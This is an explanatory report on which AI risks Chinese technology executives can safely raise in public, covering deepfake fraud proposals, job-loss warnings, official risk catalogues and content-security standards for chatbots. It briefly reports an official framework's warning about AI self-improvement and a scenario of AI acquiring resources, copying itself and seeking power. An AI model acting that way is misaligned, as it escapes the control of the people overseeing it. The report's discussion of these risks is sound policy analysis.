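# Which AI Risks Chinese Technology Executives Can Raise in Public

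## How limits on executives' speech are set and how they can be known

Chinese technology executives, whose companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems used by hundreds of millions of people, often speak in public about fraud with faked faces and voices, job losses and cyberattacks. They seldom mention the use of AI by the police and censors. No Chinese authority has published a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, so the limits have to be inferred from rules, punishments and the subjects that executives avoid. Here, "executives" means serving founders, chairs, chief executives and senior company representatives. Professors and retired executives also talk about AI risk, but they have less at stake in a company, so their freedom is a poor guide to what a chief executive can safely say.

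The pattern appears at the Two Sessions, the yearly meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body, where executives who are members submit proposals. In March 2026 Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and a member of the advisory body, told the trade newspaper China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2026) that AI needs guardrails built in beforehand. He described how an attacker standing near a robot might hijack its signal or plant a program in it. Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, has used the legislature to press for action against deepfakes. No serving executive is known to have used either body to warn about AI surveillance by the police. Secrecy cannot explain the gap. The translator David Cowhig (2026) points out in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 openly promotes AI for public safety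 and law enforcement.

### Who sets the limits

Party leaders supply the vocabulary for discussing AI risk. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is "safe and controllable". Two days later the state news agency, Xinhua (新华社, 2026), used the phrase in the headline of *强化风险意识 确保安全可控*. In September the national framework on AI safety included it as a guiding principle. On 1 December Zhang Hongshi (2026) quoted it in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, an essay for the party newspaper *People's Daily*. An executive who repeats these words is quoting the head of the party, which is probably the safest way to mention risk.

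The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and approves public AI services. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The same agency therefore decides what a founder may keep online and whether the company's next model may launch. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and political security service, is interested in AI more narrowly, as a tool that enemies can use. The two agencies' interests overlap. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* that the MSS minister's September 2026 essay on AI appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC runs.

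The party's propaganda system steers the news media, so executives can look to news coverage for the official tone. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the Straits Times columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering" after a week in which Silicon Valley figures had talked of AI destroying humanity. Chinese founders could infer from that reaction, without a directive, that such talk was unwelcome.

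These bodies have not defined in advance what executives may say. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, by the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026), explains that Chinese law requires providers and users of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that the authorities regard as a threat to national security or social stability. Whether a text complies depends on how officials judge it, often after it has appeared. Even documents without legal force can constrain companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told state television in CCTV News's (央视新闻) *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the national AI framework is not compulsory law but that regulators can measure companies against it.

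Executives who misjudge the limits can face personal consequences. Chinese authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta, and later blocked the deal. Wang compares this to the long disappearance of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, after he criticised financial regulators. Both cases show that the state can act against an executive as well as a firm, though neither involved a warning about AI, so neither marks a limit on that subject. Vague limits can suppress more speech than precise ones, because an executive who doesn't know what is allowed, but knows that a mistake may mean losing a licence or a passport, will say much less than is probably permitted. Executives also have little to gain from saying more, since bold remarks about AI risk don't sell products.

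### Three grades of evidence

The best evidence of a limit is a written rule, because anyone can check what it forbids, when it was issued and by whom. But most Chinese rules on AI cover what products publish, not what their makers say in public. These include the duty to uphold core socialist values and the national standard on content security, which means keeping illegal or politically unacceptable material out of what platforms and models produce. Wang cites tests that found systematic limits on major Chinese models' answers about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping. A chairman who discussed on stage what the company's own chatbot has to refuse would be taking an obvious risk, though this is inferred from the rules rather than written in them.

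A deletion or a penalty is weaker evidence than a rule, though often more informative. It proves that somebody objected but seldom why, because officials rarely give reasons. Some deletions would be hard to predict. By Wang's account, censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, that asked whether China was turning into an "AI island", and that warned of declining quality in creative work. The target matters too. The authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor and critic of state surveillance. Executives have good reason to take note, but because Lao is an academic, the case does not show how the authorities would treat an executive.

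Consistent avoidance is the weakest evidence of a limit and never proves a prohibition, because silence has other causes. The government may be a company's customer, or interviewers may never ask. Some founders dislike talking. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, rarely grants interviews, and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree tells every interviewer who asks that he builds humanoids because they make money. Avoidance is stronger evidence when executives talk at length about a neighbouring subject and all stop at the same point, when companies with quite different customers do so, or when somebody outside the industry has suffered for going further.

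A *tolerated* theme is a risk that serving executives raise repeatedly in public with no known penalty or deletion. A *conditional* theme is one they raise safely only in certain wording, settings or company. An *off-limits* theme is one that a rule forbids, that has led to deletion or punishment, or that executives consistently avoid. Which of these three applies matters a great deal. Tolerance is by far the easiest to establish, because a few speeches on the record are enough. The case that a theme is off-limits often has to rest on the absence of speeches about it.

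### One word for safety and security

Much of what executives say about AI risk depends on the word *anquan* (安全), which covers safety, as in accidents and loss of control (an AI system acting in ways that people can no longer correct or stop), security, as in protection from attack, and political stability. English translators have to choose between "safety" and "security". TC260, the standards committee behind the national framework, uses both on the framework's cover, with "Safety" in the document's title and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's own name. *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, from the digital policy project CADE, uses "Security" in the title of the previous edition, which is also a correct translation.

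Qi Xiangdong's interview with China Electronics News shows how broadly *anquan* can be used. Qi said that innovation without *anquan* will not go far. The dangers Qi listed include poisoned training data, which is an attack, and model "hallucination" (a model making things up), which is a malfunction. The remedies include tighter control of content. Safety engineers, network defenders and censors could all agree with this. Qi's company sells protection against several of these dangers, and Qi described its products in the same interview.

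According to Wang, the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", is political because ideological control and regime security are core to what Beijing means by "AI safety". An executive who asks for more attention to AI *anquan* has therefore endorsed something the Ministry of State Security also wants, whatever he means by the word. A translator's choice between the two English words can make him sound worried about the technology's dangers or concerned with policing.

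### The official catalogue of risks

Executives can safely mention a danger that officials have already named. Two documents from September 2026 cover a wide range of them.

The essay by the MSS minister, Chen Yixin, came out on 13 September. The finance site Jinrongjie (金融界, 2026) reproduced the passage on six risks from AI in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*. The first risk is to political security. Chen writes that China had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026, and that "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives are abusing deepfakes, generated text and images, and swarms of automated accounts. They can use these to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, stir up antagonism, and wage what Chen calls public-opinion war and cognitive war against China, which harms political, institutional and ideological security. Chen is describing deepfakes as a weapon against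 the political system, rather than as a way to swindle pensioners or impersonate celebrities. An executive who talks about deepfake fraud is therefore raising the harmless part of a subject whose political side is the MSS's territory.

Chen turns next to cyberattack, and says that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new stage. According to Chen, some states and organisations can now find large numbers of software flaws, combine them into attack paths and carry out complex intrusions automatically, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. On espionage, Chen blames foreign intelligence agencies that use intelligent crawlers and profiling tools to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. Chen also blames Chinese users who carelessly enter sensitive material into foreign AI products, and open-source agent tools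 such as "Lobster", a craze of early 2026, which Chen says let outsiders take control of devices remotely and leak users' information.

The next risk is monopoly. Chen argues that countries with a lead in AI invoke national security to impose export blacklists and technology controls, capture industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems. This is a complaint about American policy classed as an AI risk. It helps Chinese companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because they can present their commercial strategy as a remedy for an officially recognised danger.

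Chen's concerns about social governance are the closest to those of Western critics: opaque algorithms, poisoned data that amplifies existing social bias, misuse of personal information, automated decisions for which nobody can say who is responsible, and laws that keep falling behind. Chen lists warfare last, arguing that whoever uses algorithms to perceive the battlefield in finer detail and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. The example given is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

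Loss of control is not among the six, and Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times that the essay does not mention human extinction. To discuss loss of control, an executive has to turn to the other document, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260 published on 14 September as the third edition in three years. TC260 worked under the CAC's guidance and included research institutes and companies as drafters, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), from the CAC's news account, Wangxin Zhongguo (网信中国). Industry therefore had some part in writing the vocabulary its executives now use.

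TC260 sorts AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, application risks from its use, and secondary risks (also called "derivative" in the official English text) from wider effects that follow. Application risks take up about six of the eleven pages of the Chinese classification, twice as many as inherent risks. Zhang gives hallucination, misuse of data and deepfakes as examples of inherent and application risks, and systems that escape control and malicious use that endangers public safety as examples of secondary risks. Wen told CCTV News that the 2025 edition had already added effects on employment and ethics. The new edition has separate items for the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and for the risks of robots and other AI with a physical body.

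In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, including themselves, with little human help. The committee calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed human foresight and control. One of its five governing principles is to prevent loss of control. A Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traced an explicit loss-of-control scenario to the first edition, from 2024, which did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power.

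Executives can therefore borrow many risks, some as dramatic as any that American laboratories publish, but they have less freedom to borrow remedies. In the days when Chen's essay appeared, Beijing was also dismissing American calls to slow the technology down, Prashant Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

None of Chen's six risks is harm from the Chinese state's own use of AI. The wrongdoers in that passage are hostile forces, foreign spies, rival governments and careless users. Chen mentions misuse of personal information within China but doesn't say who misuses it, and describes the harm as a loss of trust among "users", which suggests a company's customers more than people being policed. Chen's examples of the danger of warfare all involve other countries' armies. In TC260's framework, no heading in the table of contents is for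 misuse by the authorities, though the text under one of them could mention it. The roles that the framework assigns are consistent with Chen's list. Government departments write rules, set standards and monitor, while companies must build safety into every stage of a product's life, according to CCTV News's (央视新闻) *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Because the state is presented as the supervisor of risk, anyone who wanted to describe it as a source of risk would have no official wording to use.

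### Control, or a debate in different terms

Wang argues that the quiet around AI in China reflects state control rather than consent. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang treats the Chinese figure with caution because censors remove unwelcome articles from the press that shaped respondents' opinions. People who do worry about AI lack the means to press for change, because the state has crushed the independent groups, lawyers and labour activists who do this work elsewhere. The state's growing use of facial recognition and predictive policing also makes it harder to organise against those technologies. On this account, executives have learned to stay within limits by watching what happened to others.

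Wang also concedes that worries about job losses and scams appear in Chinese public discussion, especially when the speaker frames them as responsible governance. This matters a great deal for executives because control of this kind depends on subject and wording, and leaves room for much discussion. The survey figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because censorship and honest enthusiasm can coexist and no poll taken under censorship can separate them. The executives' hard lessons came from a company sale and from financial regulation.

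By contrast, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a post on the blog Logogram, describes a real debate about AI risk, conducted in Chinese and mostly for Chinese listeners. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and backs the principle with one of the country's larger research programmes. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks, which were still rudimentary. The post argues that such remarks are quite unlikely to be a show for foreigners, since most come from speeches at domestic events that nobody promoted in English. It allows that some experts may speak out of vanity,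 wanting to be seen among the world's farsighted scientists.

These people are scientists, and Logogram picked them because they are among the most vocal. Two of them head state-backed laboratories. Zhang is the only one with a stated company role, as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems and so profits from concern about them. Their example shows that the subject can be discussed in public, but it doesn't show that a chief executive could sign Huang's letter.

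The blog Logogram argues that experts have considerable leeway within the "fuzzy bounds of acceptable discourse", as long as the top leadership has not settled on a clear opinion. Xi has settled the principle that AI must stay under human control, but he has left open how near the danger of losing control is and what companies should do about it. By that reasoning, executives have room to discuss those two questions. The leadership already has a policy of supporting the use of AI in policing, which implies less leeway to raise its risks.

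## Deepfakes, fraud and content security: Lei Jun's proposal to the legislature

Fraud with faked faces and voices is the clearest example of an AI risk that Chinese technology executives can raise in public. Several raised it at the Two Sessions in March 2025, state newspapers covered them favorably, and none of them is known to have suffered for it. The most prominent was Lei Jun, founder, chairman and chief executive of Xiaomi, which makes phones, electric cars and household devices. Lei is also a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. By February 2025 fraudsters were using fabricated audio and video of Lei, the singer Andy Lau and the infectious-disease doctor Zhang Wenhong to sell products, according to the OECD's *Celebrities Targeted by Deepfake Fraud* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. "I am one of the primary victims myself," Lei said in an interview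 quoted in TMTPost's *Xiaomi CEO Calls for Legislation to Tackle AI Face-Swapping and Voice-Cloning Issues* (2025).

### What Lei asked for

Xiaomi published Lei's five proposals on 4 March, and the technology news site Laoyaoba (2025) reprinted them in full. The first four would help Xiaomi's business. Lei asked for faster approval of self-driving cars, shared standards for connected electric vehicles, state support for AI devices, and a rethink of the green number plates on electric cars, which clash with some paint colours. The last proposal is about "AI face-swapping and voice imitation" (AI换脸拟声).

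The proposal opens with praise for China's progress in AI and for the popularity of the same technology in films, advertising and social media. Lei then says that abuse has created a "disaster zone" of illegal infringement. He lists violations of people's rights to their own image, misuse of personal information, fraud, and reputational damage that may be impossible to repair. Lei says the abuse is hard to police because anyone can find the source material, the tools take little skill to use, and the culprits hide well.

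Lei's main request was for a separate law. China already had rules on synthetic content, but Lei called them vague, scattered and low in legal rank, and said the responsibilities of several government departments overlapped or were unclear. Victims had to rely on isolated articles about privacy, portrait rights and reputation in general laws. The new law would set red lines for face-swapping, improve the rules of evidence and raise criminal penalties. Lei also wanted platforms to develop better detection tools and tighten their monitoring and complaints systems. He proposed public lessons in spotting fakes, aimed especially at teenagers and at old people with few digital skills.

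Lei blames the people who make and use the fakes. He divides the duty of stopping the fakes among software providers, content makers, platforms, users who pass material on, financial firms and telecoms operators, but does not include phone makers. His remark about overlapping departments criticises the state, but only for having too little law and coordination, and his remedy would give the authorities more power. He uses official phrases throughout, such as giving equal weight to security and development.

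Official newspapers covered the proposal within days. In *Lei Jun*, a Beijing Daily summary that China Youth Daily also carried, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the point that misuse posed risks to "societal governance". On 7 March, Science and Technology Daily (2025) printed the main demands in its special coverage of the session, under a headline about drawing clear boundaries for face-swapping. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) focused more on Lei's plans for self-driving cars and put those first. Sixth Tone's *Two Sessions* listed deepfakes among the session's most debated topics, whose hashtags together drew hundreds of millions of views on the social network Weibo.

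*NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025), an article in the nationalist tabloid Global Times, features Lei alongside Enzat Tohti, a political adviser from Xinjiang who wanted tighter rules on AI-generated falsehoods. Its example was a set of AI-made pictures of a "buried boy", which circulated after an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025 and were not used to sell anything. Chinese officials treat such rumours as a matter of public order, so an executive who complains about fake advertisements can end up in the same article as a campaign against rumours without having mentioned politics.

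### Other executives, and the 2026 session

Nearly ten delegates submitted proposals on the misuse of AI in 2025, according to Fu Jing of the Cailian news agency. Li Dongsheng, chairman of the television and appliance maker TCL, asked for compulsory labels on AI-generated content and clear penalties for providers that omit them, as Wang Zhen reported in *TCL, Midea Executives Propose Stricter AI Rules to Combat Deepfakes* (2025). Zhong Zheng, finance chief of the appliance maker Midea, complained that fake experts and celebrities were misleading shoppers and asked for stricter checks on AI-generated videos.

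Li suggested that providers that break the rules be fined or lose their operating qualifications. He softened this by telling Fu Jing that the penalties could start later, provided that the authorities announced them early enough for companies to prepare. Most of the cost of checking videos would fall on firms other than Xiaomi, TCL and Midea, which are mainly manufacturers and don't run large video platforms.

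Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech and AI company iFlytek and also a deputy, warned instead about hallucination by AI models. *The slippery slope*, Zhu's report for the Shanghai news site Shine, describes the fear of a "vicious circle" in which plausible falsehoods keep spreading and wear away public trust and social stability. Liu proposed a regularly updated database of trustworthy sources, with credibility labels and routine removal of false data. His warning is bolder than Lei's because it concerns a fault in the product itself rather than its misuse by criminals. But someone would have to decide which sources are trustworthy, and in China that decision would be hard to separate from censorship.

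Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the cybersecurity company 360 and a member of the political advisory body, wanted regulators to be more patient with such errors. "You can't shut them down with every mistake or piece of misinformation," he said of AI models in Zhu's report, arguing that developers could correct themselves and that tolerance would produce more companies like DeepSeek. Zhou was publicly asking for lighter regulation of model output, a sensitive subject, and a state-run outlet printed his remarks without any sign of disapproval. He did not suggest allowing any of the forbidden material.

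A year later Lei had dropped deepfakes. Gasgoo's *Lei Jun's Five Proposals* (2026) lists humanoid robots, assisted driving, training for engineers, philanthropy and industrial tourism as his topics. In March 2025, a crash had killed three university students who were using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, and regulators then slowed approvals for the technology, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Lei suggested making it a traffic offence for drivers to take their hands off the wheel and eyes off the road while using basic driver assistance. He also wanted carmakers to take responsibility for how they advertise these features and to train buyers, but he did not propose a similar offence for them.

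Liu Qingfeng's ideas that year included AI for diagnosing rare diseases, AI courses at every level of education and help for one-person companies, according to China Securities Journal (2026). Some other delegates called for permanent digital watermarks on all AI-generated content, because many people thought the existing labels insufficient, according to The World of Chinese's *Two Sessions Proposals You Shouldn't Miss in 2026* (2026). Lei's change of subject is therefore poor evidence that anyone had warned him to avoid deepfakes. They were still an acceptable topic, and by then the government had done much of what Lei and the others had requested.

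### The labelling rules and their enforcement

Much of what the executives asked for was under way before they spoke. Lei mentions in his proposal that draft labelling rules had already been through public consultation. An earlier regulation on synthetic media had applied since January 2023, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), and a Beijing court had ruled in 2024 that cloning an identifiable voice without consent can infringe a person's rights. The executives who asked for labels were therefore endorsing a policy that officials had drafted, so their requests are weak evidence of how far an executive may push. Lei went further than the others by asking for a new law.

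The labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) summarises them as requiring visible or embedded identifiers on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Embedded identifiers are stored in the file, where software can read them.

In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court added guidelines on liability that cover several of Lei's complaints. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), nobody may create or distribute a recognisable copy of another person's face or voice without consent. AI providers can be liable if they learn that their system has produced infringing content and fail to act in time, as can users who deliberately induce a system to produce it. Victims who face serious and irreversible harm can ask a court for an injunction. Lei had wanted a separate statute with heavier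 criminal sentences, which the guidelines do not provide.

Enforcement began sooner. In April 2025, the month after Lei's proposal, the CAC started a campaign against face-swapping, voice cloning and missing labels (Xinhua, *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). By November it had reported action against more than 11,000 accounts that impersonated public figures, according to Jiang's *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (2025). In February 2026 it announced penalties for unlabelled material (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026). Yonnex Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) called this the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became compulsory. A much larger campaign followed in two phases, the first of which led to action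 against more than 49,000 accounts (Hong Kong China News Agency, *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個*, 2026).

| Campaign | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Products, sites or apps dealt with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 | over 3,500 | Xinhua |
| February 2026 | over 543,000 | 13,421 | no figure | TechNode |
| From April 2026, first phase | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 14,000 | Hong Kong China News Agency |
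| Second phase, to 2 September 2026 | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 | Xinhua |

These totals measure official effort and are a poor guide to how common deepfakes are. The 2026 campaign also covered violent and vulgar material and content harmful to children, and the CAC did not publish a separate count for cloned faces and voices. The police figures are far smaller. In the first half of 2026, police investigated over 170 cases of people using AI to generate online rumours and took action against more than 190 people, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026).

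In April 2026 the CAC also penalised three ByteDance apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina, for failing to label AI-generated content properly. The measures included formal warnings and stricter accountability for the staff responsible, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Xiaomi's app store was among those that introduced stricter vetting during the campaign. Executives who ask for tougher rules on deepfakes may create work for their own companies, but these penalties were for what products did, not for anything an executive had said.

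### How a model passes the content security rules

The campaigns against deepfakes also enforce content security. Xinhua reported that during the 2026 campaign, the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot improved their labelling and tightened their review of training data and answers. Labels show where content comes from, but a truthful, clearly labelled answer can still break content security rules.

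The procedure depends first on who will use the model. In 2023 officials drafted a regulation requiring all training data to comply with the state's information controls. It would have set developers back by months because their models, like those built elsewhere, had been trained on internet sources that include material censored in China. The final version, from July of that year, covered only models whose output the public can see, according to The Star.

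A company that wants to offer such a model to the public must then file it (备案) with the CAC and meet the agency's standards. In practice, this filing works as an approval, because the company cannot legally launch the model without it. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, explains the process and the test behind it.

The test comes from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The American translators chose "Safety" for *anquan*, while the English title on the regulator's Chinese edition uses "security". The standard has separate chapters on training data, the model and protective measures, followed by an appendix of risks and another on assessment methods.

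Developers have to guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" top the list. These include undermining national unity and social stability, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security. Colville acknowledges that some of the other risks match international practice.

Developers check for these risks by putting questions to the model and judging whether its answers are acceptable. They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every kind of output and every language the service supports, and update it at least once a month. These updates continue after launch and let developers add new sensitive subjects as they arise.

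One of the bodies that drafted the standard helped write a set of sample questions, which its publishers marketed as a supplement. The questions give an idea of what counts as a violation. A model must treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, talk of Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. Academic research and public art can count as terrorism or extremism.

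Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, but added official programmes and a reminder about national unity. The test is only an illustration because it put one question to three models, but the refusals closely fit the sample questions.

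### Promising compliance without questioning the categories

Executives' companies have helped shape these rules. By Colville's count, ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the content security standards. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that influential technology companies have also succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage. The final 2023 regulation applied to fewer systems than the draft did, but the forbidden subjects stayed the same. The report doesn't say which companies, if any, brought about the change.

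Public statements are more cautious. When Zhipu applied to sell shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations was a substantial burden. The company had to act as a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal, and could not be sure of always satisfying regulators. Failure "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences", Zhipu wrote in the filing, which The Star quotes. This is surprisingly frank about the burden of censorship. But listed companies have to disclose such risks, and Zhipu described the rules as a risk to shareholders without saying they were wrong.

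Zhou Hongyi's plea for patience has the same limit. Executives can say that compliance is expensive, that models make mistakes or that penalties should start later, but no serving executive is known to have said publicly that a subject should be removed from the list of 31 risks.

Executives have good reasons to stay silent. Anyone who proposed removing an item would have to explain why a model should be free to discuss, say, Taiwan's democracy, and by the logic of the sample questions, that explanation could itself count as undermining national unity. The speaker's company would also need the CAC's approval for its next model. This is inference, however, because no executive is known to have suffered for criticizing the standard. The categories are off-limits in the weak sense that executives consistently avoid them.

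### Deepfakes of leaders and deepfakes made for the state

Executives who warn about deepfakes describe harm to people like Lei, to doctors and entertainers, and to the shoppers who trust them. No serving executive is known to have publicly discussed deepfakes of Chinese leaders, or deepfakes that the Chinese state makes or pays for. Executives can therefore raise the subject safely as long as the deepfakes are made by criminals and the damage is to someone's money or reputation.

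Officials do discuss political fakes. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed them first among AI's dangers, and Jiang Guoli, head of the police's criminal investigation bureau, said in July 2026 that AI-related crime can endanger national security. In June the authorities acted against accounts that had used AI to invent stories and videos about the armed forces. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on AI-Generated Military Misinformation* (2026) describes the harm as damage to morale and to the reputation of military personnel. A chief executive could probably repeat the general warning, but describing an actual fake of a leader would be much riskier, because the description would spread some of what the censors want to remove.

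Executives might have more ordinary reasons to avoid the subject. Fake advertisements drive away their companies' customers, while platforms presumably remove a fake of a leader before many people see it. Political deepfakes are also outside an appliance maker's business. The silence about leaders is therefore only modest evidence of a limit on what executives can say in public.

To raise the risk of deepfakes made for the state, an executive would have to present the authorities as deceivers, whereas Lei's proposal describes them only as the people who write and enforce the law. Content security presents a similar problem because it is partly a use of AI by the state to control information, although executives speak of it as a duty their companies carry out.

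A proposal on hidden cameras from the 2026 session shows a similar boundary. The World of Chinese reported that Xu Lijin, a board director of a robotics company and a member of the political advisory body, wanted a separate criminal offence for secretly filming private spaces. Xu also asked for indicator lights on recording devices and a system to trace each device from factory to user. AI glasses had recently added to the problem of hidden cameras in hotels, rented flats, hospitals and bathhouses. The proposal targeted voyeurs and the manufacturers who supply them, not police cameras.

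## Job losses: Chen Deli of DeepSeek at Wuzhen

In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen, near Hangzhou, that AI would eventually replace most human jobs. Lei Jun complained about criminals who misuse AI, but Chen warned about what his own company's product would do if it worked as intended.

Chen shared the stage with the founders of five other young Hangzhou technology companies, including Unitree. The press calls the six companies the "six little dragons". DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, sent Chen in his place, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025). DeepSeek's only other public appearance since its model became famous that January was Liang's televised meeting with Xi Jinping, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.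 The government was by then holding DeepSeek up as a symbol of Chinese technical strength, which may have given Chen more freedom to speak than a researcher from a less prominent company would have had.

### What Chen said

The fullest account is Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, an English version of the whole session. The moderator, Alibaba Cloud founder Wang Jian, asked Chen how openness could help AI benefit society. Chen, who had already praised open source and the official idea of a "shared future in cyberspace", answered with a timetable.

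Chen said people and AI may enjoy a honeymoon for the next three to five years. AI can't yet do many jobs alone, so people who use it create more value, and technology companies should be "evangelists" who make it cheap and accessible. In five to ten years, he said, AI will start replacing some jobs, and companies should become "whistleblowers" who tell the public which jobs will go first and which skills will lose value. In ten to twenty years, he said, AI may replace most jobs and the social order will face major shocks. Companies should then be "guardians of humanity" who at a minimum protect human safety and help to reshape society. Digitimes' *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* uses "forewarners" instead of "whistleblowers", a milder word that doesn't imply exposing wrongdoing.

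Chen argued that the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. He said it produced tools that assisted human intelligence, and new jobs replaced the old ones, but AI is itself a form of intelligence and can become smarter than people. Geopolitechs' summary from the day of the session adds that AI may not create enough new jobs to replace those lost, a point that is less explicit in the transcript. Chen's pessimism depends on this point, and he gave no data for it or for his dates.

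Chen also thought that nobody could stop the process. In his view, a company that wants excess profits from AI has to capture the value created by replacing human labour, so some company will always push ahead. He called himself "an optimist on technology and a pessimist on society".

In the transcript, Chen does not propose a law, a tax, unemployment insurance, retraining or slower adoption, and the state plays no part in his forecast. Leaving the government out spared him from saying whether current policy was adequate. It was also bold, because the party regards shaping society as its own role and Chen was offering technology companies a share of that role.

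The other speakers were more cheerful. Huang Xiaohuang, whose company Manycore makes design software, said that AI was reducing creative office jobs he had thought secure. He treated this as a business problem, saying that with fewer human customers, Manycore would charge for robots. Feng Ji of the games studio Game Science said that DeepSeek's cheap, open models had made him more optimistic, though he worried about a few companies monopolising AI. In closing, Wang Jian said that people used to talk about whom AI would replace, but "today we talked about who AI can help", although Chen had predicted the end of most work in the same session.

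### How the remarks were received

Chinese media reported the warning. Digitimes drew on the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. AI Proem's *China's AI 'Six Dragons' Mapped Out Ambitions and Caution in Wuzhen*, compiled from Yicai, Caijing, Xinhua and WeChat blogs, includes Chen's prediction that AI could replace most knowledge workers. The Chinese outlet TMTPost put the warning in the headline of an English report, *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*, which was still online in 2026. An English page staying online is weak evidence that posts in Chinese did too, but there is no known deletion of the remarks and no known penalty for Chen or DeepSeek.

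At least one state newspaper left the warning out. Science and Technology Daily's *Wuzhen Summit Highlights Open Source, Global Collaboration* (2025), published in English a week later, quotes Chen at some length on open source but doesn't mention jobs. The omission is weak evidence of official displeasure, because editors choose quotations to fit a theme.

*DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) described AI's social dangers as a topic "Beijing has spent years trying to bury". That was out of date by November 2025, at least on employment, because officials had already begun to describe the risk to jobs in writing.

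### What officials and judges say about jobs

Executives can predict job losses in general terms, particularly if they make companies responsible for the remedy, because officials do the same. Official thinking about jobs changed quickly, according to Matt Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. In early 2024, he asked about a dozen people who inform Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks, and they put jobs sixth. When he repeated the survey in early 2026, jobs came second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, but policy documents moved in the same direction.

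The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for assessments of AI's risk to employment. The following month, the second edition of the national safety framework predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". Chen was therefore expanding on a danger the state had already named, although his claim that most jobs would disappear went well beyond the official wording. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised measures on AI and employment, and in March the new five-year plan included a passage on the subject.

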